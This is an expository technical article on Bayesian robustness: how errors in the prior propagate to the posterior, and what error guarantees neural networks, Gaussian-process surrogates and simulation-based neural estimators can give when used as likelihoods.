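Suppose the likelihood is exact and only the prior is wrong. Errors in the likelihood can build up with each observation, but the prior enters Bayes' theorem only once, so its relative error stays the same size however much data arrive. This error has little effect on the posterior if the working prior has nearly the same shape as the correct one in the region the data favour, but the effect can be large if the working prior is zero or far too small there.

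### The ratio between two priors never changes

Write π for the ideal prior and π̃ for the working prior. Dividing one posterior by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\tilde\pi(\theta\mid y)}{\pi(\theta\mid y)}=\log\frac{\tilde\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}+\log\frac{Z}{\tilde Z}$$

The likelihood has cancelled, and the last term is the same for every θ. Data can therefore shift all the log-ratios by the same amount but cannot change the differences between them. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest log-ratio over some set of parameter values. R is the same before and after updating, for any data and any likelihood that is positive on that set. Smith and Rigat (2008) call this property isoseparation in *Isoseparation and Robustness in Finite Parameter Bayesian Inference*. Smith and Daneshkhah state in *Large Incomplete Sample Robustness in Bayesian Networks* that essentially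 no other measure of distance has this property.

In the medical example, suppose the working prior probability of disease is 2% instead of 1%. The prior odds are then 2.02 times too high, and the posterior odds are too high by the same factor after each positive test. After one positive test, the odds are 18.4 to 1 instead of 9.1 to 1, and the probability of disease is 95% instead of 90%. After a second positive test, independent of the first, the odds are about 16,500 to 1 instead of 8,200 to 1. Both probabilities are then above 99.98%, so the error in the prior barely changes the probability of disease.

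As with likelihood errors, the total variation distance between the posteriors is at most tanh(R/4), where R covers all parameter values. A working prior within about 10% of the ideal one everywhere therefore keeps the distance to at most 0.05, regardless of the number of observations. This holds even when the likelihood is wrong, as long as both posteriors use the same one. Smith and Rigat stress this condition and summarize the result: "All similar priors will give similar, if possibly erroneous, posterior densities."

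Ordinary updating cannot reduce R, but flattening the distribution before each update does. Some models of quantities that drift over time do this by raising the current distribution to a power α below 1 before each new observation. Smith and Rigat show that each such step multiplies R by α. If α is 0.95, R falls to 0.6% of its original size after 100 steps.

### Closeness in total variation

A small total variation distance between the priors guarantees much less than a small R does. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* proves that if the likelihood is scaled so that its peak is 1, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors.

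The 2 is unnecessary. Suppose the ideal prior gives the larger evidence, so that Z ≥ Z̃ (if not, swap the two). Then π/Z − π̃/Z̃ is at most (π − π̃)/Z. Multiplying by the likelihood, which is at most 1, and integrating over the values where the difference between the posteriors is positive gives

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{posterior}}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{TV}_{\text{prior}}}{\max(Z,\tilde Z)}$$

The medical example can reach this limit exactly. Suppose the working prior gives the disease a probability of zero instead of 1%, an error of 0.01 in total variation. With the likelihood scaled to 1 for a sick patient, Z is 0.0111, so the limit is 0.01/0.0111, or 0.90. The ideal posterior probability of disease is 90% and the working one is zero, so the distance is also 0.90. Raising the prior from 1% to 2% is an equally large error in total variation, but it moves the posterior by only 0.05. This error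 is much smaller in relative terms because it only doubles the odds of disease instead of reducing them to zero.

Cvetković and Lie also give a lower limit. For two priors with the same evidence, it reduces to

$$\frac{L_{\min}}{Z}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{prior}}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}_{\text{posterior}}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{TV}_{\text{prior}}}{Z}$$

where L_min is again the lowest likelihood. They conclude that sensitivity to the prior will in general grow as Z falls. As with their result for likelihoods, the limit is too weak to show this by itself, because L_min/Z never exceeds 1.

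Cvetković and Lie also prove that different priors always give different posteriors if the likelihood is positive everywhere. The posteriors can be identical only if the data rule out the values on which the priors disagree. In one of their examples, one prior is uniform from −2 to 1 and the other from −1 to 2, so the total variation distance between them is 1/3. Data that exclude everything outside −1 to 1 make the posteriors identical.

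### A prior of zero

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero has a posterior probability of zero whatever the data. If the prior is very small but not zero, enough evidence can still make the hypothesis probable. For example, if the prior odds of disease are 1 to 1,000,000 and each independent positive test multiplies the odds by 900, three positive tests bring them to 729 to 1.

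When θ is continuous, the working posterior can concentrate near a wrong value. Suppose someone is sure that a coin's chance of heads is at most 0.6, uses a uniform prior from 0 to 0.6, and sees 700 heads in 1,000 flips. The posterior puts about 95% of its probability between 0.593 and 0.6. A reader who saw only that posterior would think the data had determined the chance of heads precisely.

Much smaller gaps in the prior eventually have the same effect. Sprungk removes a tiny interval around the true value from a continuous prior. This can change the prior by as little as desired in total variation, but with enough data the posterior settles on a value outside the gap, and its distance from the ideal posterior approaches 1.

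David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who see enough of the same data will come to agree on the probability of future observations, provided nobody rules out what others consider possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational agents who are "not too opinionated". The two people in the example of Acemoglu and colleagues also come to agree on the probability of future observations.

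The effect of the prior can also persist when the parameter is close to zero. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 healthy people, gets no positives, and wants to estimate the false-positive rate θ. Two common default priors are the uniform distribution and the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)) and so rises steeply near 0 and 1. They give estimates of 0.1% and 0.05%. After a million tests with no positives, the estimates are one in a million and one in two million. The second is still half the first, and the posteriors are still 0.30 apart in total variation, further than the priors, which are 0.21 apart. The difference persists because the log-ratio of the priors grows without bound as θ approaches zero, and each additional negative test concentrates the posterior closer to zero.

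Smith and Daneshkhah describe the same problem in evolutionary trees, where researchers observe only the root and the tips. The posteriors for the hidden branching points often concentrate near probabilities of zero, so the prior can matter even in very large samples. They add that these probabilities are often the ones of scientific interest.

### Replacing part of the prior with anything

Someone who is 90% satisfied with a prior might ask what would happen if the other 10% were completely different. Statisticians call this ε-contamination: the prior becomes (1−ε)π + εν, where ν can be any distribution. Let P be the posterior probability of an event A under the original prior, and let L_A and L_B be the highest likelihoods inside and outside A. Sprungk quotes the exact range from earlier work on robust Bayesian analysis:

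$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)Z\,P}{(1-\varepsilon)Z+\varepsilon L_B}\;\le\;\text{new probability of }A\;\le\;\frac{(1-\varepsilon)Z\,P+\varepsilon L_A}{(1-\varepsilon)Z+\varepsilon L_A}$$

The posterior probability of A is highest when the whole contamination is on the single value inside A that fits the data best, and lowest when it is on the best-fitting value outside A. The table shows the result for a coin that lands heads in 70% of its flips, when any distribution may replace a tenth of a uniform prior.

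| Event | Flips | Probability under the uniform prior | Range with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads above 0.5 | 20 | 96% | 88% to 97% |
| Chance of heads above 0.5 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Chance of heads above 0.7 | 20 | 45% | 31% to 62% |
| Chance of heads above 0.7 | 1,000 | 49% | 12% to 88% |

With more data, every prior in the class leads to the same conclusion about whether the coin favours heads, but the probability that its chance of heads exceeds 0.7 depends more on the prior. Before any flips, this probability ranged only from 27% to 37% across the class. The data widened that range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

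The extreme answers come from priors with a spike just above or just below 0.7, the observed frequency. Hardly anyone would hold such a prior before seeing the data. Requiring ν to be symmetric with a single peak, for example, excludes these priors and usually narrows the range. The full range is still useful as a quick test, because a conclusion that holds under every possible contamination needs no further checking against errors of that size.

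### Stable estimation

Leonard Savage, with the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, gave conditions under which a person can ignore the details of a prior altogether. Their paper *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) calls this the principle of stable estimation. It compares the posterior from the real prior with the posterior from a flat one, and it needs a region of parameter values with these properties:

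- The likelihood, rescaled to have a total area of 1, has only a small area α outside the region.
- The logarithm of the prior density varies by no more than a small amount R inside the region.
- The prior density outside the region is never more than M times its lowest value inside, where M may be large but Mα must be small.

Inside the region the two posteriors have nearly the same shape, by the ratio argument. Outside it, the flat prior's posterior has probability α and the real one at most Mα/(1−α). Adding the two sources of error gives

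$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{R}{4}\right)+\frac{M\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose 100 thermometer readings average 23 degrees, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1 degree. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the real prior is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. For the region from 22.6 to 23.4, which extends four posterior standard deviations either side of the average, α is 0.00006, R is 0.096 and M is about 1.3, so the posteriors are at most 0.024 apart. The actual distance is 0.005.

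The principle is useful because it requires little knowledge of the prior. Someone unsure whether their prior had a mean of 18 or 21 might still be sure that it hardly varied over an interval of less than one degree. If two people both meet the conditions with a bound of 0.024, their posteriors must be within 0.05 of each other.

The conditions fail if the prior has a spike in the region. Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 flips. A flat prior gives a probability of 98% that the coin favours heads. A prior that puts probability one half on the coin being exactly fair, and spreads the other half evenly, gives a probability of 92% that it is fair. The prior still matters after ten thousand flips, and the choice between these two depends on whether exact fairness was a serious possibility.

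Smith and Rigat extend the idea to any two priors, even if neither is flat. Isoseparation holds on every region, so the bound depends only on the range of log-ratios where the posterior is concentrated, plus a term for the tails. This makes the ratio argument useful in many more cases. For example, two normal priors with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.1 have a log-ratio that grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, so R is infinite over all parameter values, but it is only 0.02 over an interval of width 0.2.

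If the slopes of both log densities are bounded, R shrinks in proportion to the width of the region. Smith and Rigat show that the distance between the posteriors then falls almost as fast as 1/√n when the working posterior is normal. An analyst who knows only that posterior's mean and variance can still guarantee a rate of about 1/n^(1/3). Both rates assume that the posterior narrows at the usual speed.

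More parameters weaken the guarantee. If the parameters are independent under both priors, the values of R for the separate parameters add up. Smith and Daneshkhah apply this to Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. Each variable has one set of probabilities for every combination of values its direct influences can take. With ten yes-or-no variables, a network without links has 10 sets, a tree has 19, and a network with every possible link has 1,023. If each set adds the same amount to R, the fully linked network needs far more data before its answers become reliable.

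That comparison is a worst case, because R is calculated as if every error pushed in the same direction. The standard deviation of the log-ratio across the posterior is often a better guide to the distance. If the parameters are also independent in the posterior, this standard deviation grows only as the square root of the number of parameters, so it is about 10 times larger for the fully linked network than for the unlinked one, whereas R is 102 times larger.

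### Why the tails of the prior matter

Stable estimation applies when the data fall where the prior is fairly flat. When the data fall far out in the tail, two similar priors can give very different posteriors. James Berger gives a standard example in *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (1985). An expert says that θ is equally likely to be positive or negative and has an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. A normal distribution with a variance of about 2.2 fits that description, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. The two are 0.19 apart in total variation.

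A single measurement of θ, with normal noise of variance 1, now gives 10. The posterior mean is 6.9 under the normal prior and 9.8 under the Cauchy prior, and the posteriors are about 0.9 apart. At θ = 10 the Cauchy density is nearly 90 million times the normal density, although both priors fit what the expert said equally well.

The normal prior pulls every estimate 31% of the way towards zero, so the estimate is always a compromise between the expert's opinion and the measurement, and the pull grows with the size of the surprise. Under the Cauchy prior, the pull is only about 2/x when the measurement x is large, so the expert's opinion has little effect on the estimate after a big surprise. This is sensible if experts make gross errors more often than instruments do. If the instrument is more likely to make them, the analyst needs heavier tails in the noise distribution instead.

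Heavy tails also make the location of the prior less important. Suppose two Cauchy priors are centred at 0 and 1,000, each with quartiles one unit either side of its centre. The priors are 0.999 apart in total variation. If 10,000 readings with unit noise have an average of 1, the posteriors are only 0.004 apart, because both priors are nearly flat across the narrow range consistent with the data. With normal priors of standard deviation 1 and the same centres, the posterior means differ by 0.1, which is ten times the posterior standard deviation, so the posteriors hardly overlap.

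Smith and Daneshkhah therefore recommend priors with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Their theorem requires the ideal prior's density to be at most some fixed multiple Λ of the working prior's. Λ is only 1.7 if the working prior is Berger's Cauchy distribution and the ideal prior is his normal distribution, but no finite Λ exists if the roles are reversed.

The theorem also excludes ideal priors that fit the data much worse than the working prior. For a measurement of 10, the evidence is about 90,000 times larger under the Cauchy prior than under the normal one. Someone whose carefully considered prior was normal would have good reason to reconsider it after such a measurement.

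### How data can wash out the prior and still make it matter more

A familiar claim is that data wash out the prior, so that people who start with different priors end up agreeing. Another familiar claim, that the posterior becomes more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate, seems to contradict it. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, support the second claim by differentiating the posterior with respect to the prior. If the likelihood is scaled to peak at 1 and the prior puts no positive probability on any single value, the size of the derivative is exactly 1/Z. For the coin with 70% heads, 1/Z is 4 after 20 flips and 28 after 1,000.

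Paul Gustafson and Larry Wasserman found the same growth in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference* (1995), even for smooth perturbations with the same tails as the original prior. They looked for the perturbation with the largest ratio of posterior distance to prior distance. That ratio usually grows like n^(k/2), where k is the number of parameters, so it grows like √n with one parameter and n^5 with ten.

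Both claims are true because washing out concerns two fixed priors as the data grow, while the derivative concerns the worst possible change to the prior, chosen anew for each data set. The table compares a uniform prior with three alternatives, for a coin that lands heads in 70% of its flips in every data set.

| Flips | Density rising in proportion to θ | 1% moved to between 0.69 and 0.71 | 1% moved to a spike at 0.70 |
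|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.0008 | under 0.0001 | 0.74 |

Each entry is the total variation distance from the result of the uniform prior. The rising density starts 25 times further away than the other two, but its effect shrinks like 1/√n because its slope is gentle near 0.7. The block between 0.69 and 0.71 has little effect at first. Its effect is largest when the posterior is about as wide as the block, then shrinks as the posterior narrows to fit inside a region where the prior is flat. Only the spike's effect keeps growing, and this requires the spike to sit at the frequency observed in the data, which nobody knows in advance unless a theory predicts that exact value.

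Gustafson and Wasserman's worst perturbations are smooth bumps that can become narrower as n grows, so one is always about as wide as the posterior. Smith and Rigat exclude them by setting a single limit in advance on how steeply the log of any prior can change. The distance between posteriors then shrinks with n instead of growing, and barely depends on the distance between the priors. For example, of the three alternatives, the rising density starts farthest from the original prior but gives the closest posterior after 100 flips.

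An error in the prior affects estimates less than it affects probabilities. Diaconis and Freedman also calculate the sensitivity of the posterior mean, c. A small change in the prior can move c by at most the total variation distance between the priors, multiplied by the range of (θ − c)L(θ) and divided by Z. As data accumulate, that range and Z shrink at the same rate. For the coin with a uniform prior, their ratio is about 0.48 in any large sample, so a 1% error in the prior moves the estimate by at most about 0.005. Cutting a gap in the prior, as Sprungk does, gives nearly the same figure, because a gap from 0.695 to 0.705 keeps the estimate 0.005 from the truth however many flips there are. Someone who only needs the coin's bias to two decimal places can usually ignore an error of that size. It matters to anyone who relies on the posterior's stated uncertainty, because the posterior's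 standard deviation is only 0.0014 after 100,000 flips.

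## What neural networks and other function approximators can guarantee

The bounds on likelihood errors assume that the size of the error is known, so anyone who uses a fitted function, such as a neural network, as the likelihood has to establish that size first. The best-known theorem about neural networks shows only that a network with a small error exists. It also bounds the absolute error, which is the less useful kind of error to bound for a posterior.

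### The universal approximation theorem

A neural network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of simple curves. Each of its m nodes multiplies the inputs x by a set of weights w, adds a constant b and feeds the result into a fixed function σ, the activation function:

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube, where each input lies between 0 and 1, and every ε > 0, there is a neural network G with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. The network's activation function can be any continuous function that approaches 0 as its input goes to −∞ and 1 as its input goes to +∞. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the result to any continuous activation function that is bounded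 and not constant. Later theorems also cover the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones.

The case of a single input shows why this works. A node with a very large weight is almost a step function, and a sum of steps is a staircase. A likelihood with one peak, scaled to a height of 1, rises from near 0 to 1 and falls back. A staircase with fifty steps up and fifty down, each 0.02 high, stays within about 0.01 of it. Cybenko's proof covers any number of inputs, but it works by contradiction, so it does not construct the network. It also gives no upper bound on the number of nodes or the size of the weights needed.

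The family of networks is universal because every continuous function has a network in the family that comes close to it. The approximation is also uniform, meaning that one error bound holds at every point. Either property can occur without the other. A straight line uniformly approximates the sine curve between −0.18 and 0.18, with an error below 0.001, but straight lines are not universal. For activation functions with jumps, Hornik's theorem guarantees only a small average error, so errors can still be large in small regions.

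The theorem does not cover training. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on a finite set of examples, and it can produce a network that fits even those examples poorly, or one that fits them well but is inaccurate at other points.

The theorem also needs a continuous target. Suppose the noise in a reading is equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. The likelihood is then 1 for values of θ within 0.5 of the reading and 0 elsewhere. A continuous network must pass through every value between 0 and 1, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere near each jump. Cybenko shows that the region of large errors can be as small as we like, and that a network can confine it to a thin band just outside each jump. But after 1,000 readings the exact posterior lies between two jumps only about 0.002 apart. If each band is 0.001 wide, up to about half of the working posterior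 could fall on values that the data rule out.

### Fitting the likelihood or its logarithm

Suppose a network approximates the likelihood of one reading with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The likelihood is scaled to peak at 1, and the network's output is 0.001 too high everywhere. This error hardly matters near the peak. Five standard deviations from the peak, the exact likelihood is 0.0000037, so the network's output is about 270 times the exact value.

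Now there are ten readings and a flat prior from −10 to 10. Nine of the readings lie close to 0 and average exactly 0, and the tenth is 5. The ideal posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The tenth reading has almost no influence on the working posterior, because the extra 0.001 is much larger than the reading's true likelihood near 0. The working posterior has a mean of 0.006, and the two posteriors are 0.55 apart in total variation. If the network's output were 0.001 too low instead, the tenth reading would have a negative likelihood near 0, and the calculation would give negative probabilities.

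Fitting the logarithm avoids both problems. If the log-likelihood of the full dataset is continuous on a closed, bounded region that contains all of the prior's probability, then for any ε > 0 the universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network is within ε of it everywhere in that region. That network's posterior is within tanh(ε/2) of the ideal one, so a small enough ε brings it as close to the ideal as we like.

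A log-likelihood is not continuous where the likelihood reaches zero. For a coin, the log-likelihood falls to minus infinity as the chance of heads approaches 0 or 1. The remedy is to fit the log-likelihood only for chances between 0.01 and 0.99 and set the prior to zero outside that range. After 14 heads in 20 flips, this discards about a billionth of the posterior.

### Outside the fitted region

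A network of rectified linear units computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. Suppose the prior is flat and we take a single reading of 0 with unit noise, so the exact log-likelihood is −θ²/2. A network fits it between −3 and 3 with a bend every 0.5 and is exact at each bend. Between bends, the straight pieces lie below the curve by at most 0.5²/8, or 0.031. A constant error doesn't change the posterior, so ε is half of that, and the error between −3 and 3 moves the posterior by at most 0.008.

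Beyond 3 the last piece continues with a slope of −2.75, so the tail of the working posterior falls exponentially, like e^(−2.75θ), whereas the ideal tail falls like e^(−θ²/2). The two posteriors are less than 0.01 apart in total variation, which is good enough for most purposes. But the probability that θ exceeds 6 is about 4 in 10 million under the working posterior instead of 1 in a billion, so an estimate of that risk would be too high by a factor of more than 400.

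A worse case is a network with one more bend at 3 and a slope of +0.5 beyond it. This network fits the region from −3 to 3 just as well. With a flat prior, however, the working likelihood now has infinite area, so we cannot normalise it and there is no posterior. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 makes the area finite, because the prior's logarithm eventually falls faster than any straight line rises, but more than 99.9% of the working posterior then lies in a false peak around θ = 50.

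Sigmoid networks level off far from the data, which also makes the area infinite if the prior is flat over all values of θ. One solution is to limit the prior to the fitted region. Another is to start from a simple function with the right tails, such as −θ²/2 scaled by a rough guess at the width, and train the network to learn only the difference. Far from the data, the quadratic term then outweighs any straight piece of the network's output.

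### A false factor that depends on the parameter

For each value of θ, the exact likelihood is a probability density over the data, so it integrates to 1 over all the data that could have occurred. A freely fitted function need not. Let c(θ) be its integral over the data, and let q be the proper density that remains after dividing by c(θ). After n independent observations, the working posterior is

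$$\tilde\pi(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,c(\theta)^n\prod_{i=1}^{n}q(y_i\mid\theta)$$

If c is the same for every θ, it cancels. Otherwise it acts like an error in the prior, except that it gets stronger with every observation.

Suppose q is exactly right for the thermometer, with unit noise, but c(θ) = e^(0.01θ). This false factor changes by only 1% per degree, yet it shifts the posterior exactly as the thermometer's 0.01-degree bias did.

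The effect is far greater when the unknown is the size of the noise. The density of a normal reading y with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is proportional to (1/σ)e^(−y²/2σ²). If a function has the right shape for each σ but omits the factor 1/σ, then c(σ) is proportional to σ. The remaining factor, e^(−y²/2σ²), always increases with σ, so under a flat prior the working posterior does too, whatever the data.

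Neural density estimators avoid the problem because they are built to keep the total probability at 1. Some output the means, widths and weights of a mixture of normal distributions. Others, called normalising flows, transform a simple distribution with an invertible function. For any other fitted likelihood, c(θ) is worth computing numerically at several values of θ to see whether it varies.

### Why a small training error may not be enough

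Training usually minimises the mean-square error over points drawn from the prior. That average can be tiny while the error is large in the small region where the posterior lies.

If five coins each land heads 700 times in 1,000 flips and each has a uniform prior, the range within two posterior standard deviations of the peak is 0.058 wide for each coin. The corresponding box for all five coins contains nearly 80% of the posterior but only 0.058⁵ of the prior, or about 7 parts in 10 million. A million training points drawn from the prior would therefore include, on average, fewer than one point in the box.

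Suppose the fitted log-likelihood is too low by 5 in the half of the box where the first coin's chance of heads is below 0.7, and exact everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error over the prior is 0.003, which would look excellent in a training report. But the working probability that this chance exceeds 0.7 is about 82% instead of about 50%. A test on fresh points from the prior would almost certainly miss the error too. A uniform bound of 0.003 on the error would have ruled this out.

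The remedy is to train in rounds, using each rough posterior to choose where the next training points go.

### Gaussian-process surrogates

Mathematicians have proved that the working posterior converges to the ideal one for some surrogates, such as Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process interpolates between N runs of a computationally intensive model at chosen parameter values, called design points. It predicts the model's output at all other parameter values and gives a variance that is zero at the design points and larger between them.

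Stuart and Teckentrup (2016), in *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions*, assume that the parameters lie in a bounded closed region, that the model's predictions are bounded and smooth, and that the noise is normal with a known variance. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1; total variation is at most √2 times as large. If L̃ is the likelihood based on the predicted values, they show that

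$$\text{Hellinger distance}\;\le\;C\left(\int\pi(\theta)\,\bigl|\log\tilde L(\theta)-\log L(\theta)\bigr|^2\,d\theta\right)^{1/2}$$

where C does not depend on N, provided that the largest error stays below some fixed limit as N grows.

A small mean-square error is therefore enough for convergence. This is consistent with the example of the five coins because C contains negative powers of the evidence Z, which are large when Z is small. For the five coins, with the likelihood scaled to peak at 1, Z is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem guarantees that, for fixed data, the approximate posterior converges to the exact one as the number of model runs grows, but it usually doesn't let a user work out how close a given surrogate's posterior is.

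The speed of convergence depends on the number of parameters K. The error is controlled by the largest gap in the design, the greatest distance from any parameter value to the nearest design point. If the log-likelihood has six derivatives with finite mean square, the error of a suitably smooth Gaussian process on a regular grid shrinks like N^(−6/K) after N runs. Reducing the error tenfold takes about twice as many runs with two parameters and 46 times as many with ten. The theory also requires more than K/2 derivatives, so models with more parameters must be smoother. In practice people also use the same runs to estimate the settings of the Gaussian process, such as the distance over which values are correlated. *Convergence of Gaussian Process Regression with Estimated Hyper-parameters* (2019) extends the results to that case.

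Stuart and Teckentrup also study posteriors that use the surrogate's variance. One option is to average the likelihood over the Gaussian process's distribution over functions. If the process predicts a single reading with variance k(θ) and the noise has variance 1, the averaged likelihood is a normal density with variance 1 + k(θ). Suppose the predicted reading for some θ is 4 units from the actual one. Using the prediction alone, the log-likelihood is 8 below its peak, which nearly excludes that θ. If k is 3 there, the averaged log-likelihood is only 2.7 below the same peak. That θ remains plausible until someone runs the model there, and the posterior is wider where the surrogate's variance is larger.

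### Random approximations

Some approximations are random by design, such as comparing the model with a random subset of a large data set, or adding noise to a numerical solution to represent the solver's error. Lie, Sullivan and Teckentrup (2017), in *Random forward models and log-likelihoods in Bayesian inverse problems*, extend the Gaussian-process results to such cases. They bound the typical Hellinger distance by an average of the log-likelihood error over both the prior and the randomness.

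Their conditions mainly rule out rare cases that can dominate the average, where the random likelihood is enormous or its evidence is close to zero. *Error bounds for some approximate posterior measures in Bayesian inference* (2019), a later review by the same three mathematicians, describes one condition as requiring the approximate likelihood to be neither too concentrated nor too broad.

One of their applications replaces J readings with N random weighted sums of them. They prove that the error of the posterior falls like 1/√N when the random weights are bounded, and leave open what happens when the weights are normally distributed. Le and colleagues (2017) had earlier analysed the method and found that about ten sums were enough to give nearly the same best-fitting parameters as a large data set.

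Ten sums are not enough for the posterior, however. With 1,000 thermometer readings, unit noise and random weights of +1 or −1, the best-fitting temperature from ten sums is typically wrong by about a third of a degree, much as if we had kept only ten readings. But the working posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.03 degrees, as if it used all 1,000. In general, with J readings and N sums, the peak moves by about √(J/N) posterior standard deviations. Reducing that to a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 100,000 sums, a hundred times the number of readings. The constant in Lie and colleagues' theorem grows at least as fast as J^(3/2), which is enough to allow for this shift.

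### Learning from simulations

In many sciences, people can simulate data for any θ but have no formula for the likelihood. They draw many values of θ from the prior, simulate a data set for each, and usually reduce each data set to a few summary statistics S, such as a mean and a variance. A neural density estimator can then learn from these pairs of parameters and data in two ways.

| | Neural likelihood estimation | Neural posterior estimation |
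|---|---|---|
| The network learns | the density of S for each θ | the density of θ for each S |
| To get a posterior | multiply by the prior, then draw samples | insert the observed S |
| If the prior changes | reuse the network | retrain or reweight |
| Training limits the error averaged over | simulated S, for θ drawn from the prior | simulated S |

Neural posterior estimation needs no separate calculation of Z. Its training maximises the average log-density that the network q gives to the true θ of each simulation. With unlimited simulations, that average is

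$$E\bigl[\log q(\theta\mid S)\bigr]=E\bigl[\log\pi(\theta\mid S)\bigr]-E_{S}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\theta\mid S)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training minimises the second, which is the KL error of the posterior averaged over simulated data. If that average is 0.01, at most 1% of simulated data sets can have an error above 1. This bound is reassuring about a real data set only if that data set looks like a typical simulation. If it is more unusual than 99% of simulations, its error could be arbitrarily large.

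### How many simulations are enough?

*The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which these methods work. The summaries S must converge as the number of observations n grows, with errors that shrink at a known rate, usually 1/√n. At some parameter value θ₀, the model's summaries must converge to the same limit as the observed summaries, a condition Frazier and colleagues call compatibility. The prior must put enough probability near θ₀, and the posterior must change smoothly with S. The network's average KL error at the observed summaries' limit must be at most γ², where γ shrinks as the number of simulations N grows.

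Their first theorem states that the working posterior then concentrates around θ₀ at the usual rate plus γ. The second states that if γ shrinks faster than 1/√n and the exact posterior given the summaries approaches a normal distribution, the working posterior approaches the same distribution. Its intervals are then as trustworthy as the exact ones. Two more theorems give similar results for neural likelihood estimation. Since that method also needs a sampling step, they recommend learning the posterior directly in most cases.

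The required number of simulations depends on the smoothness of the posterior, β, which is roughly its number of derivatives, and on the number of parameters and summaries together, d. Apart from logarithmic factors, N must grow at least like

$$n^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta)}$$

With 1,000 observations, 5 parameters, 10 summaries and β = 10, this is about 178,000. If β is at least d, then n^(3/2), or about 32,000, is enough. These figures assume that the network learns as fast as any method could for a function of that smoothness. Frazier and colleagues know of no proof that the networks in use do so, and the universal approximation theorem cannot be used to prove it because it gives no rates.

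They tested the predictions on two simulators. One generates microscopic inclusions in a block of steel, and the unknown is the rate at which they occur. The other is the g-and-k distribution, a flexible curve whose skewness is hard to estimate. The table shows how often intervals contained the true value in 100 repetitions with 1,000 observations each.

| Simulations | Inclusion rate, 80% interval | Inclusion rate, 95% interval | Skewness, 80% interval | Skewness, 95% interval |
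|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| 6,900 | 87% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 95% | 91% | 99% |

With too few simulations the intervals are too wide, so the posterior is less certain than the data justify. This is safer than intervals that are too narrow, and it is consistent with the training objective, which penalises a network heavily for giving low density to the true θ. The steel example has 7 parameters and summaries in total and needs about 32,000 simulations for reasonable intervals. The g-and-k example has 11, and its 80% intervals are still too wide after a million simulations. Approximate Bayesian computation, an older method that keeps only the simulations whose summaries fall close to the observed ones, took more than ten million simulations on the steel example.

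### When real data do not look like the simulations

All of these guarantees require compatibility, which may fail when the simulator is wrong. Frazier and colleagues illustrated this failure with a time series in which each value is a random shock plus fractions θ₁ and θ₂ of the two shocks before it. The shocks have variance 1, so the variance of the series is 1 + θ₁² + θ₂², which is at least 1. They set the observed variance to 0.99 or 0.01 and measured the KL error of the network's posterior. More simulations reduced the error at 0.99 but not at 0.01.

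Sampling noise explains the difference. In a series of 1,000 values, the sample variance has a standard deviation of about 0.045 even when θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, so the simulations include many series with a variance near 0.99. A variance of 0.01 is 22 standard deviations below the mean. No realistic number of simulations would produce one, so the network's output there is extrapolation.

Extrapolation can do harm even when the exact posterior is easy to calculate. Suppose a simulator draws 100 readings with mean θ and noise of standard deviation 1, and the summaries are the sample mean and the sample variance V. With a nearly flat prior, the exact posterior is normal, centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, and does not depend on V. Suppose the network's posterior is the same except that it is centred on the sample mean plus 0.1 × (V − 1). In the simulations V rarely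 differs from 1 by more than 0.3, so the average KL error is only 0.01.

The real instrument has noise of standard deviation 2, so V is about 4. The network now centres the posterior 0.3 too high, or three posterior standard deviations, and the KL error is 4.5, about 450 times the average in training. More simulations would make the false slope smaller, but they would all have V near 1, so they could not rule out a curve that matches the right answer there and bends away from it beyond the simulated range.

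Approximate Bayesian computation is less exposed to this kind of error because it uses only simulations near the observed summaries. Wang and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to neural networks by concentrating training on simulations close to the real data. Frazier and colleagues suggest this method when few simulations fall near the observed summaries, but it cannot help if the simulator never produces anything similar to the real data. Others have proposed networks that learn summaries on which the simulator and the real data agree, or that allow for a mismatch between them, but Frazier and colleagues note that these methods still lack a rigorous theory.

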